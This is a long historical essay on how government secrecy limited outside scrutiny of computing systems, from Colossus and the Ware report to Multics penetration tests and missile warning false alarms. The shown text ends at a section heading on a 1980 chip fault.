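# How secrecy around state computing programs limited outside scrutiny of their risks

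## What classification hides and who can still check

Governments have built many of their most important computing systems in secret. Since the Second World War these have included codebreaking machines, networks that watch for missile launches, ciphers, databases of intercepted communications and machine learning tools for intelligence analysts. When a commercial system goes wrong, customers, competitors, journalists and academic researchers can notice. Far fewer people can observe a secret system, and most of them work for the organization that built it. Who finds the faults in these systems, and does secrecy delay their discovery or prevent it?

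The most important potential reviewers are outsiders, meaning people who do not work for the program, report to it or take its pay. Whether they can examine the program depends on exactly what the government has hidden, and on access rules that involve more than whether a document is marked classified.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Only approved people may see classified information, and anyone who discloses it can face criminal or administrative penalties. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the American system as a mix of executive orders, public laws and administrative directives. Most of the working rules are in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009). It sets three levels, which differ only in the harm an official expects from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally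 grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The information must also fall into one of eight categories. These include cryptology, scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. An official may therefore lawfully classify a computer's weaknesses. The same order forbids classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. In practice the permitted and forbidden reasons are hard to tell apart, because a serious flaw in a warning computer is both a vulnerability and an embarrassment, and an outsider who suspects it was classified to prevent embarrassment cannot read the document to find out.

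A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a given level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*, that person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and show a "need to know" the particular material. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or for sensitive positions in October 2022, roughly 5 million of them tied to the Defense Department. Because of the need-to-know rule, hardly any of them could have learned how a given program's software worked simply by asking.

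Compartments restrict access further, admitting only those cleared people who need a particular secret. In intelligence work the usual form is Sensitive Compartmented Information, which the Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)* defines as information about certain intelligence sources and methods, open only to people with a Top Secret clearance, a need to know and a further approval. The military equivalent is the special access program. Some of these programs are unacknowledged, so only the people admitted to them know they exist. Compartments can even restrict the Information Security Oversight Office, the unit of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may admit only the office's director.

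### Five things a government can keep secret

A program can be secret in one respect and open in another, so it helps to separate what officials are hiding.

- That a system exists. Britain hid its wartime codebreaking computer, Colossus, until the 1970s.
- How it works. An agency may sell or hand out an encryption device and refuse to publish the algorithm inside.
- How well it works. A military command may keep to itself how many false alarms its missile warning computers give in a year.
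- How officials use it. The public may know of a surveillance database and have no idea whose names analysts type into it.
- The standard by which officials judge it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models.

Keeping a system's existence secret shuts out different people than keeping its operating history secret. Someone who has never heard of a system cannot request its records or sue over it. An engineer with the full design but no operating history can find logic errors, but not how often the operators have stopped believing the alarms.

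A hidden standard is the easiest of the five to overlook, because agencies often publish something that resembles one. In *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2023) gave US defense and intelligence agencies credit for releasing AI principles such as reliability, safety and accountability, but pointed out that these are too general to settle hard cases. For example, a commitment to reliability does not specify how often a language model may make things up before an intelligence agency should stop using it.

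### Who can check, and what each needs

Independent experts need the system itself or an accurate description of it, and they need to be free to publish so that other experts can correct them. Reporters can manage with less technical detail, but they need documents or people willing to talk. Both can file requests under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for government records. But under the exemption described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, agencies may withhold records that an executive order keeps secret for defense or foreign policy, if the records are "in fact properly classified". A requester can argue in court that a record doesn't meet that condition, but has to do so without having seen it. Historians have a slightly better route, since an agency may waive the need-to-know requirement for historical research, but the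 system has usually gone out of service by the time they study it.

Courts need a case brought by someone who can show that the program affected them, which is hard when the use of the system is secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government applications for surveillance behind closed doors, avoids this difficulty but hears mostly from the government. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that Congress required the executive branch to review the court's significant opinions for release, and that the public learned from the redacted texts how certain programs ran and whether agencies had obeyed the rules. Patel infers that agencies could release more about secret AI than they commonly assume. That seems right for information about legal compliance, but it is less clear that outsiders could learn much about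 the quality of the software from court opinions.

To check a secret program, a legislature must know that it exists and have members or staff who can understand the answers to their questions. Under *10 USC 119*, the Defense Department must notify the congressional defense committees before it starts a special access program. The Secretary of Defense may leave details out of the reports to those committees on national security grounds, and must then give them only to the chairman and ranking minority member of each. That leaves two legislators per committee who can ask questions, and neither is likely to be an engineer. Patel doubts that Congress has the expertise to evaluate AI systems even with fuller information. In the book Patel was reviewing, Deeks raises the more basic worry that lawmakers may not learn enough to know which incidents deserve an investigation.

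Inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate their own agencies, need technical staff, access to the compartment, and some protection from the agency head whose programs they examine. Formal access does not guarantee staff or protection. Patel writes that the privacy and civil liberties offices, which do related work inside the same agencies, have historically lacked both access and resources. In July 2025, Patel described sweeping cuts to oversight staff.

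Cleared reviewers are outsiders who receive a security clearance to examine a program and accept limits on what they may publish. They need access to every compartment relevant to the question, enough time, and a sponsor willing to hear bad news. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the US executive branch with access to classified material, is a standing example. The weakness of such reviews is that readers of a public summary have to trust the reviewers' judgment because they cannot retrace the reasoning.

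Whistleblowers already have the knowledge but lack a safe way to pass it to somebody who can judge it. The 2009 White House order tells people with authorized access to challenge classification they think is improper, protects them from retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. But that procedure only covers whether information should be classified. An engineer who believes the machine is faulty has to go to an inspector general, a congressional committee or, at the risk of prosecution, a newspaper.

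Machine learning makes the job harder for all of these people. Deeks calls the result a double black box. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as ordinary national security secrecy and the inner box as the opacity of the AI itself. Deeks says that even government lawyers with every clearance they need may struggle to trace the data that a contractor used to train a system.

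### The arguments for and against secrecy

Most critics of classification accept, in some form, three strong arguments for secrecy. Adversaries adapt to what they learn. Intelligence sources disappear once exposed, and exposing human sources can get people killed. An enemy who learns of a weakness can exploit it before anyone repairs it.

All three appear in a report whose main purpose was to attack overclassification. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, examined the secrecy of military science. It was led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, and its members included Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb. These insiders had long experience of secret work, and they concluded that the system needed "major surgery". They thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90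 percent. They wanted research and early development to be mostly open, with secrecy concentrated on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. They also wanted every classified document to have an expiry date, generally between one and five years away.

The task force reasoned partly that technical secrets do not last. Its "guess" was that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. It observed that Britain and China had developed hydrogen weapons without much delay, despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions. These figures concern foreign powers and do not show how long a secret can be kept from a country's own citizens. The members suspected that classification sometimes works better against friends than against enemies.

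The rest of their reasoning was about quality, which bears more directly on faults. They wrote that classification can do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". They thought isolation and limited accountability to scientific peers were making classified laboratories worse. After looking closely at Eighth Card, a special access research program, they decided that the restriction should never have applied, because such limits keep out competent people with ideas to offer. They also credited the 1946 decision to release wartime research with greatly widening the American lead in computer technology. That example is suggestive at best, since much else happened in American computing after 1946.

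Some members of the task force thought the country would gain from complete openness, but the group judged it impractical. It favored secrecy about weaknesses in working systems, particularly until they were repaired, on the condition that the restrictions not result in "lack of recognition of the problem or in failure to remedy the situation". The case for hiding a flaw depends on somebody fixing it, and outsiders who do not know about the flaw cannot check whether that is happening.

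The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) starts from the idea that secrecy is a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, was led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It accepted that some secrecy saves lives but objected to the volume of secrecy and the lack of any check on it. Officials had made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995, just under 400,000 of them at Top Secret, and more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old remained closed. The commission found that policymakers themselves went without information as a result, and that accountability within the secrecy system "barely exists".

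The commission proposed a statute that would require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Secrets would lapse after ten years unless an agency recertified them, and after thirty years only demonstrable harm would justify keeping them. Congress did not pass the statute. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive (2016), a private institute that collects declassified records, testified two decades later that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. Agencies do sometimes open up without being forced. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of a book by Moynihan in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the executive branch began most of the reductions in secrecy of the 1990s, and that the Department of Energy had declassified far more since 1993 than in the previous five decades combined. The longer trend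 is not encouraging, though. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still looking for ways to manage a growing volume of classified material.

Both bodies relied on the judgment of experienced people and on a plausible mechanism, which is that secret programs have fewer critics, so fewer of their mistakes get corrected. Neither based its case on a comparison of how often secret and open programs fail.

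### Kerckhoffs's principle

By then, cryptographers had known a sharper version of the argument for a century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The one that made him famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key, the short piece of information that correspondents share and can change at will. Too many people in an army have to carry this equipment, and the enemy might capture a set in any battle.

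In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs described how the French war ministry learned by accident that its cipher was weak. During a war between Russia and Turkey, the ministry received an enciphered telegram on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading the message without it. The officer succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed such overconfidence in weak ciphers partly on a complete lack of serious work on codebreaking, and argued that he was not being a bad citizen by discussing the problem publicly.

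The principle tells designers what to assume but does not require anyone to publish, so an agency can build a cipher that would survive exposure and still keep it secret. Without outside testing, however, the agency has only its own judgment that the cipher would survive. The principle is also harder to apply to other systems. Petitcolas generalizes it into the advice that any secret is a potential point of breakage, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. A cipher key meets that standard, but an informant's identity and the location of a radar station do not. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for ciphers, and extending it to a missile warning network requires further justification.

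### A test for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare programs as different as a cipher and a missile warning network:

1. What did insiders know about the fault?
2. What did outsiders find once they could look?
3. How long was the gap between the two? The count starts when insiders learned of the fault or, if none of them did, when the system went into use.
4. Would openness plausibly have changed the outcome?

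The last question, whether outside scrutiny would have made a difference, matters most and is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. If engineers inside a program knew of a fault and their superiors would not pay to fix it, secrecy mattered only if publicity would have led to the repair being funded. If outsiders eventually got in and found nothing the insiders had missed, then secrecy probably did little harm on that point, however long it lasted. Faults also go unnoticed for years in open systems, so a long delay in finding one is, by itself, little evidence that secrecy was the cause.

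The known cases are also a biased sample, however carefully each one is studied. Outsiders can study only the secret programs that became public through a leak, a lawsuit, an accident or an agency's decision to release its files. Leaks and accidents tend to expose programs that went badly, which makes secret programs as a group look worse than they are. Agencies may prefer to declassify programs that went well, and the worst faults may be in programs that are still secret. Outsiders cannot measure these conflicting biases, so the known cases can show how secrecy hid a fault or delayed its repair, but not how often. The evidence most favorable to secrecy is especially hard to find, because if engineers secretly repair a weakness before any adversary notices it, there may never be a public record.

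## Codebreaking computers and the first security studies, 1943 to 1976

Britain kept the existence of Colossus secret for about thirty years. Post Office engineers built the first machine in 1943 for Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center whose staff later formed the intelligence agency GCHQ. Colossus targeted Tunny, the British name for a cipher machine that the German high command used for teleprinter messages to its army commanders.

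### How Colossus attacked Tunny

A teleprinter sends each character as five signals, each on or off. As Copeland explains in *Colossus*, the Tunny machine disguised a message by adding a second character, the key, to every character of the text. The result was off in each position where the two characters' signals matched, and on where they differed. With 1 for on and 0 for off, M is 00111 and N is 00110, so adding them gives 00001, which is T. Adding N to T gives M again, so a receiver whose machine produced the same key could recover the text automatically.

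The key came from two sets of five wheels. The "chi" wheels all moved one step with every character. Two more wheels controlled whether the "psi" wheels all moved or all stood still. The designers meant this irregular motion to strengthen the cipher, but it was its main weakness.

On August 30, 1941, a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters twice, with small changes, on the same wheel settings. Adding the two intercepted texts together cancelled the key. John Tiltman, a veteran codebreaker, took ten days to disentangle the two messages from what remained, which exposed the key. By January 1942 the mathematician William Tutte had used it to work out the basic structure of the Tunny machine, which nobody at Bletchley had ever seen. Kerckhoffs had warned armies not to rely on keeping a cipher system's design secret, and Tunny's stayed secret for about seven months after its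 first radio link opened in June 1941.

The codebreakers still had to find the starting position of the wheels for each message. From October 1942 the Germans took these positions from a codebook and stopped broadcasting them, and a month later Tutte devised a statistical way to find them. For each character of the intercepted message, a codebreaker added the first two of the five digits, then wrote 0 if the sum matched the previous character's and 1 if it didn't. The codebreaker did the same for the chi wheels, from a trial starting position, and compared the two rows of digits.

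With the wrong starting position, the two rows matched about half the time by chance. With the right one, only the psi wheels and the German text could make them differ. The psi wheels' row was about 70 percent zeros because the wheels often stood still. The text's row was about 60 percent zeros, partly because operators habitually repeated certain characters. The two main rows matched wherever the psi and text rows were both 0 or both 1, since two 1s cancel. The chance of that was 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent, close to the 55 percent that Copeland gives for favorable cases.

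In a message of 10,000 characters, that means roughly 5,400 agreements, where chance would give about 5,000. The difference is far too large to be luck, but finding it was laborious. The first two chi wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 combinations of starting positions to try. Trying them all took nearly 13 million comparisons for one stage of one message.

The mathematician Max Newman had a machine built to do the counting. It ran two loops of paper tape side by side, one carrying the message and the other the chi pattern. The tapes stretched and slipped out of step, and the machine sometimes gave different answers to the same problem. Thomas Flowers, a Post Office engineer, proposed replacing the second tape with electronic valves (vacuum tubes) that would generate the chi pattern inside the machine. Staff at Bletchley doubted that so many valves could work together reliably,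 so Flowers went ahead without their agreement. Colossus had about 1,600 valves and read 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, a tape of 10,000 characters passes in two seconds, and testing all 1,271 positions takes about 42 minutes.

Colossus took in digital data, stored patterns electronically, performed logic on them, counted the results and printed the counts, all without help once started. Operators could change the logic with plugs and switches, and within weeks two codebreakers had found a second use for it. For these reasons historians call it an electronic computer, though a specialized one. It did little arithmetic beyond counting, and it could not store a program in memory as modern computers do. Neither could ENIAC, the US Army's machine for calculating artillery trajectories. ENIAC began work at the end of 1945, by which time Bletchley had run ten Colossi.

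### Dismantled machines and silent staff

After the war the British broke up eight of the ten Colossus machines and moved the other two to GCHQ, which used them until about 1960. Accounts of the destruction conflict. Copeland reports that the order came from Winston Churchill. In *Turing, Churchill, and the Colossus*, Bruderer says it is false that Churchill had every machine destroyed, and quotes Tony Sale, the engineer who later rebuilt Colossus, as saying that the drawings were burnt in 1960. Bill Marshall, who repaired a Colossus for GCHQ in the 1960s, understood that much of the design information was lost at the end of the war. He worked from a few circuit diagrams and was not allowed to know what the machine was doing, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*.

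The staff had signed the Official Secrets Act, which makes disclosure a crime, and officials told Flowers that the secret would last indefinitely. Few people had much to disclose, because work at Bletchley was compartmentalized. Thousands worked there, but only a handful were allowed near Colossus, as the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* recounts.

Some of the secrecy had a practical purpose. GCHQ says it kept using Colossus's capabilities until the early 1960s, and Copeland describes one postwar job as checking that the tapes used for British diplomatic ciphers were random. Copeland also speculates that Britain may have sold captured Tunny machines abroad and read the buyers' messages, which would explain much of the secrecy.

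The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley, was passing decrypted Tunny messages to Moscow in 1943. Soviet intelligence therefore learned about three decades before the British public that Britain could read this traffic, though it may not have known about the codebreaking machine.

### Brian Randell's inquiry

Details of Britain's wartime codebreaking computers began to emerge through the inquiries of Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle. In *A Turing Enigma*, Randell (2012) recalls that in about 1971 he was collecting papers on the origins of computers for a book when a colleague asked why Alan Turing was missing. Randell could find almost nothing about Turing's war work. He then noticed that Jack Good, a Bletchley veteran, had briefly mentioned a "classified, electronic" British machine of 1943 in a journal article. Randell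 wrote to other veterans. Most replied guardedly, but one, Donald Michie, told him the machine's name, Colossus.

Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify the project. Heath refused in a letter in January 1972, saying that a "sensitive wartime operation" still had "important current implications", as quoted by the BBC. For some time, the letter was the only unclassified official document Randell knew of that in effect admitted Britain had built an electronic computer during the war. Randell had also pleaded for somebody to write the history within living memory, even if it stayed classified, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. Heath agreed to this, and one of the project's engineers wrote a secret technical account, which Sale later found essential for the reconstruction.

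In spring 1974 the government relaxed its ban on mentioning Ultra, the intelligence that came from decrypted German messages. Frederick Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* then made Bletchley famous, though it barely mentioned computers. Randell tried again through Leonard Hooper, a former head of GCHQ, and succeeded in part. In October 1975 the government released photographs of Colossus with a short note. It also let Randell interview the designers, provided that officials could approve the resulting paper.

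The officials made fairly small changes, which mainly removed any explicit sign that the machines had broken codes. Computer Weekly quotes Randell as saying he was "asked not to imply" this purpose. He could still cite Winterbotham's book, so most readers would have guessed it.

Randell presented the paper at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in June 1976, to an audience that included John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two main designers. The organizers hurriedly added an evening session so that Randell and Allen Coombs, who had taken over the Colossus project from Flowers, could answer questions. According to *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams, 2018), this session revealed much more than the paper had. Randell kept reminding Coombs of the Official Secrets Act, but Coombs sometimes ignored him. A record of the evening survives partly because Williams had hidden a tape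 recorder in a briefcase.

The partial release led to mistakes. A 1977 BBC television series explained that Colossus had broken codes but named the wrong German machine, and the error took years to correct. Officials allowed Flowers to publish an account of the first Colossus's hardware in 1983, but forbade him to mention its functions or the weaknesses it had exploited. The United States released wartime documents on those functions in 1996. Britain released the main technical history, a 500-page report from 1945, in June 2000.

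Even the basic dates became unreliable. Flowers always remembered Colossus as working at Bletchley in December 1943, but his diary, which came to light only after his death, shows that the machine arrived on January 18, 1944 and did its first job on February 5.

### Lost credit, lost knowledge and hidden risk

For thirty years, standard histories called ENIAC the first electronic digital computer, and Flowers had to watch its designers receive the acclaim. In October 1973 a US federal court struck down the ENIAC patent. It found, among other things, that ENIAC's designers had derived the basic idea from the physicist John Atanasoff, who had built a smaller electronic machine in Iowa. The court did not know about Colossus, so its long public inquiry into who invented the computer left out the British machines altogether. Knowing about them would probably not have changed the judgment, because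 the court invalidated the patent anyway and American law at the time disregarded secret use in a foreign country.

It is harder to measure how long secrecy delayed knowledge than how long it delayed credit. Copeland calls the destruction of the Colossus machines a heavy blow to science and to British industry. But the most useful general lesson of Colossus was that large numbers of valves could compute reliably, and the public learned this from ENIAC soon after the war. Newman and Turing also applied what they had learned to peacetime projects, though they could not tell anyone where it came from. Newman's group at Manchester ran the world's first electronic stored-program computer in 1948. Flowers told Randell that a shortage of money, not know-how, had stopped his own team from continuing. But outsiders waited more than fifty years for an account of the codebreakers' statistical methods.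 In the 1970s, GCHQ secretly discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and secrecy again delayed both knowledge and credit.

Colossus is weak evidence that secrecy hides danger. No released account describes a fault in it that insiders overlooked and outsiders later found. Codebreakers could also check their work, because a wrong wheel setting produced gibberish instead of German. Staff dealt quickly with faults that did appear. When the second Colossus would not run properly on the eve of its deadline, an engineer worked into the small hours and fixed it with a few extra resistors. If Britain did sell Tunny machines, the buyers faced a hidden risk, but Britain intended it.

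### The Ware report

The Pentagon offers a better example of hidden risk. In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, each at a separate terminal. Until then, the military had protected classified data mainly by locking up the whole computer, and operators could clear the machine between jobs. Neither precaution worked when a person with a Top Secret clearance and a person with none could use the same processor at the same time from different buildings.

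In 1967 the Defense Department's research agency set up a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. Its members came from the NSA, the CIA, universities and computer companies. It reported through the Defense Science Board in February 1970. That same year, a separate task force for the board, led by Frederick Seitz, criticized overclassification.

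The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) divided shared computers into closed and open systems. In a closed system, everyone had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line. The task force thought existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. In an open system, some users had no clearance and some terminals and lines had no protection. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure an open system, and that it was unwise to put classified information into one unless a significant risk of accidental disclosure was acceptable. It also warned that software safeguards alone would never be enough.

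The task force explained in its report that operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's resources, had grown too large for anyone to test under every possible condition. It thought the most serious software risk was probably incomplete design, meaning loopholes that the designers had not foreseen. A user might open one accidentally by doing something unusual, or an attacker might search for one. Programmers could also leave "trap doors", hidden entry points that bypass the controls.

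The Pentagon marked the report Confidential. According to a notice at the front, it contained "no information not available in a well stocked technical library" or unknown to computer experts, and little or nothing directly attributable to classified sources. But government representatives had helped write it, and readers would take it for an authoritative statement of what the Defense Department was likely to require, so classifying it was a "prudent step to control dissemination".

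That explanation does not identify any fact that would help an enemy. It is also hard to reconcile with the task force's covering memorandum, which recommended sending the report to other government agencies, industry and research groups because computer makers would eventually have to build the safeguards. Some of the working papers were more sensitive, or at least carried higher markings. A draft by the task force's Computer Security Technical Panel (1968) was classified above Secret as long as its appendix was attached, and the government did not release it until 2005.

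Ware (1979) writes in a foreword to the reissued *Security Controls for Computer Systems* that defense agencies and their contractors could get the report, but civil agencies and most of industry generally could not. The Pentagon's research agency declassified it on October 10, 1975, five years and eight months after its completion, and Rand reissued it for a wider readership only in 1979. By then many of its ideas had appeared in the technical literature, although Ware thought that some material, including a formal scheme for enforcing classification rules by computer, had still not been published elsewhere.

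Outsiders therefore lost less than the dates suggest. The report's discussion of how intruders subvert a system rests largely on a conference paper that two other researchers had published in 1967. A diligent engineer at a bank could have assembled most of the argument from a library. But the engineer could not have shown a manager an official finding that nobody yet knew how to make an open shared system secure. The report was classified because of its authority, which would also have been its main value to a civilian buyer.

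### What the penetration tests added

The Ware report predicted loopholes, and over the next few years attack teams searched working systems for them. The best public account is *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), written by two Air Force officers. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts had estimated that running separate machines for each level, and related inefficiencies, might be costing it $100 million a year. The Air Force's candidate for a shared computer was Multics, a Honeywell system designed from the start with security in mind.

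Karger and Schell found weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures of Multics. One weakness was that the operating system did not properly check the values that users' programs passed to it. They showed how an intruder could then forge a user's identity, reach the password file, alter the system's logs and install a trap door. They judged Multics significantly better designed than its competitors but unfit for open use, though they thought it could serve in a benign setting where everyone held at least a Secret clearance. Ware's group had drawn much the same line between closed and open systems.

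Karger and Schell's agreement with the Ware report was only partly independent, because some of the reasoning came from the same small circle. They started from a 1972 Air Force planning study led by James Anderson, who had served on Ware's technical panel. The history article *Project Spaceman* says that Anderson's study took up concepts from the Ware report while the report was still classified. But the break-ins were new evidence, and the Air Force approved Karger and Schell's 1974 report for public release, so anyone could read how the break-ins worked more than a year before the Ware report came out.

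Publication helped in some ways. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell had turned down an early Air Force proposal to improve Multics because it considered the system secure enough already. The tests provided evidence that it was not, and a strengthened Multics followed. The report also described how a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, could secretly insert trap doors into everything it translated. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, read about the idea, built a working version and made it famous in a 1984 lecture.

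However, openness did not guarantee scrutiny. During the project, the testers planted a harmless trap door in Honeywell's development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report contained a hint about the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error message. The Air Force ordered the work stopped in August 1976, by which time the faults of shared computers were on the public record.

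In a secret test from 1976 to 1978, a British Defence Ministry team attacked a hardened version of the ICL 2900, a mainframe that government departments were buying, and found its operating system surprisingly robust. *Project Spaceman* reports that the team was also constrained because hardly anyone in Britain had the skills to join it.

The Multics report was unusual because it was public. In it, Karger and Schell wrote that attackers had repeatedly broken into other widely used systems, including IBM's, and that most accounts of these break-ins were severely restricted, often without justification. These restrictions probably hid more from outsiders than the classification of the Ware report did. A company running the same IBM software could read the general warning in a library but could not look up the particular holes in that software. Seitz's task force had accepted secrecy about weaknesses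 while somebody was repairing them. Karger and Schell thought that patches could not repair these systems and that they needed a fundamental redesign. On that view, keeping the holes secret did not give anyone time to fix them and could delay the redesign.

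## False alarms in missile warning computers, 1960 to 1983

The Multics testers had to break into a military computer to prove that it was unsafe, but missile warning computers showed their faults in ordinary use, when they sometimes signaled attacks that were not happening. American newspapers reported the main false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within days, while a comparable Soviet alarm in 1983 stayed secret until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The two countries also differed in many other ways, which limits what this comparison can show about the effects of secrecy.

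### How a warning system reaches a judgment

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system detects missiles in two steps. Satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and compare it with the heat patterns of known Soviet missiles. Minutes later, radars on the ground should pick up the missiles themselves. Because the two kinds of sensor depend on different physics, an event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

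Most of the data went to computers at NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, sent its results to the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some data on submarine-launched missiles straight from the sensors, so their officers could compare these with NORAD's results.

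A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. Officers assessed warnings in up to three stages of telephone conferences. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" whenever the sensors picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, who could start protecting aircraft on the ground. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by 1980.

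Errors could enter at several points. A sensor might detect a real object that the software mistook for a missile. Test data might get into the live analysis. Or a machine might garble a correct analysis when turning it into a message. Making the satellites less sensitive would have reduced false detections but risked missing a launch.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on October 1, 1960. The Air Force historian Thomas Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* that its search radars each projected two flat fans of radio energy, one a little above the other. A computer could estimate a missile's path from its passage through the fans. The Air Force also wanted tracking radars at Thule, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit delayed them, and workers only began building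 Thule's tracker in October 1960.

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that on October 5 the Thule site reported a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the rising moon. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of Thule's intended range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, takes roughly three hundredths of a second, but echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, and the equipment treated the late echoes as quick returns from something much closer.

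Time's *Television Actuals* recounts that the computers showed no launch point for the objects and predicted no impact points. NORAD's commander decided that this was not an attack. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, Brainerd Holmes, an engineer who had led work on the network, realized what had happened when he heard the signals described over the telephone. Engineers had a reliable fix within weeks. Accounts still disagree about whether the command post was calm or close to panic, and about the number of supposed missiles, which ranges from dozens in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* to nearly 1,000 in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*.

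Secrecy probably made little difference here. The fault appeared on the fifth day of operation, and *Time* was already calling the episode famous while Holmes was working on the American moon program. The press also learned of a later false alarm within months. *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), by the newspaper reporter Richard Fryklund, describes how a false signal in late 1961 sent loaded bombers to the runways during a four-minute alert.

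Wright points out that the system's designers had not considered the moon. The US Army had publicly bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946, so both insiders and outsiders could have known the physics. Ray's history, which records that Thule opened without its tracker, stayed classified until after 2009. Whether a tracker would have prevented the mistake is uncertain.

### Test data on live screens, 1979

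On November 9, 1979, NORAD was testing software on its new computer system, the 427M, with a simulated Soviet attack. The simulation reached the live warning displays, and the system automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within about a minute, officers at the other posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, which White House aide William Odom forwarded to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

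By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the plane without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces how the news spread. Press reports on November 11 said that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which was a distortion, because nobody knew how the simulation had entered the live system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the precise failure "could not be replicated". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

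Officials with access to the secret account did not understand the alarm much better than newspaper readers did. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called Brown's memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that it was impossible to tell what had happened, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Carter wrote on the memo that the alarm had been a serious mistake and that Brown should have reported it immediately.

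The publicity also reached Moscow. On November 14 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before the newspapers reported it. American officials replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting. He wrote in a secret memo that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them was disturbing.

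NORAD officers told Hart in December 1979 that, before the alarm, they had recommended a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. Brown assured Carter that the alarm could not recur because a new rule prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating the connection and warning everyone concerned.

### A faulty chip and an unchecked message, 1980

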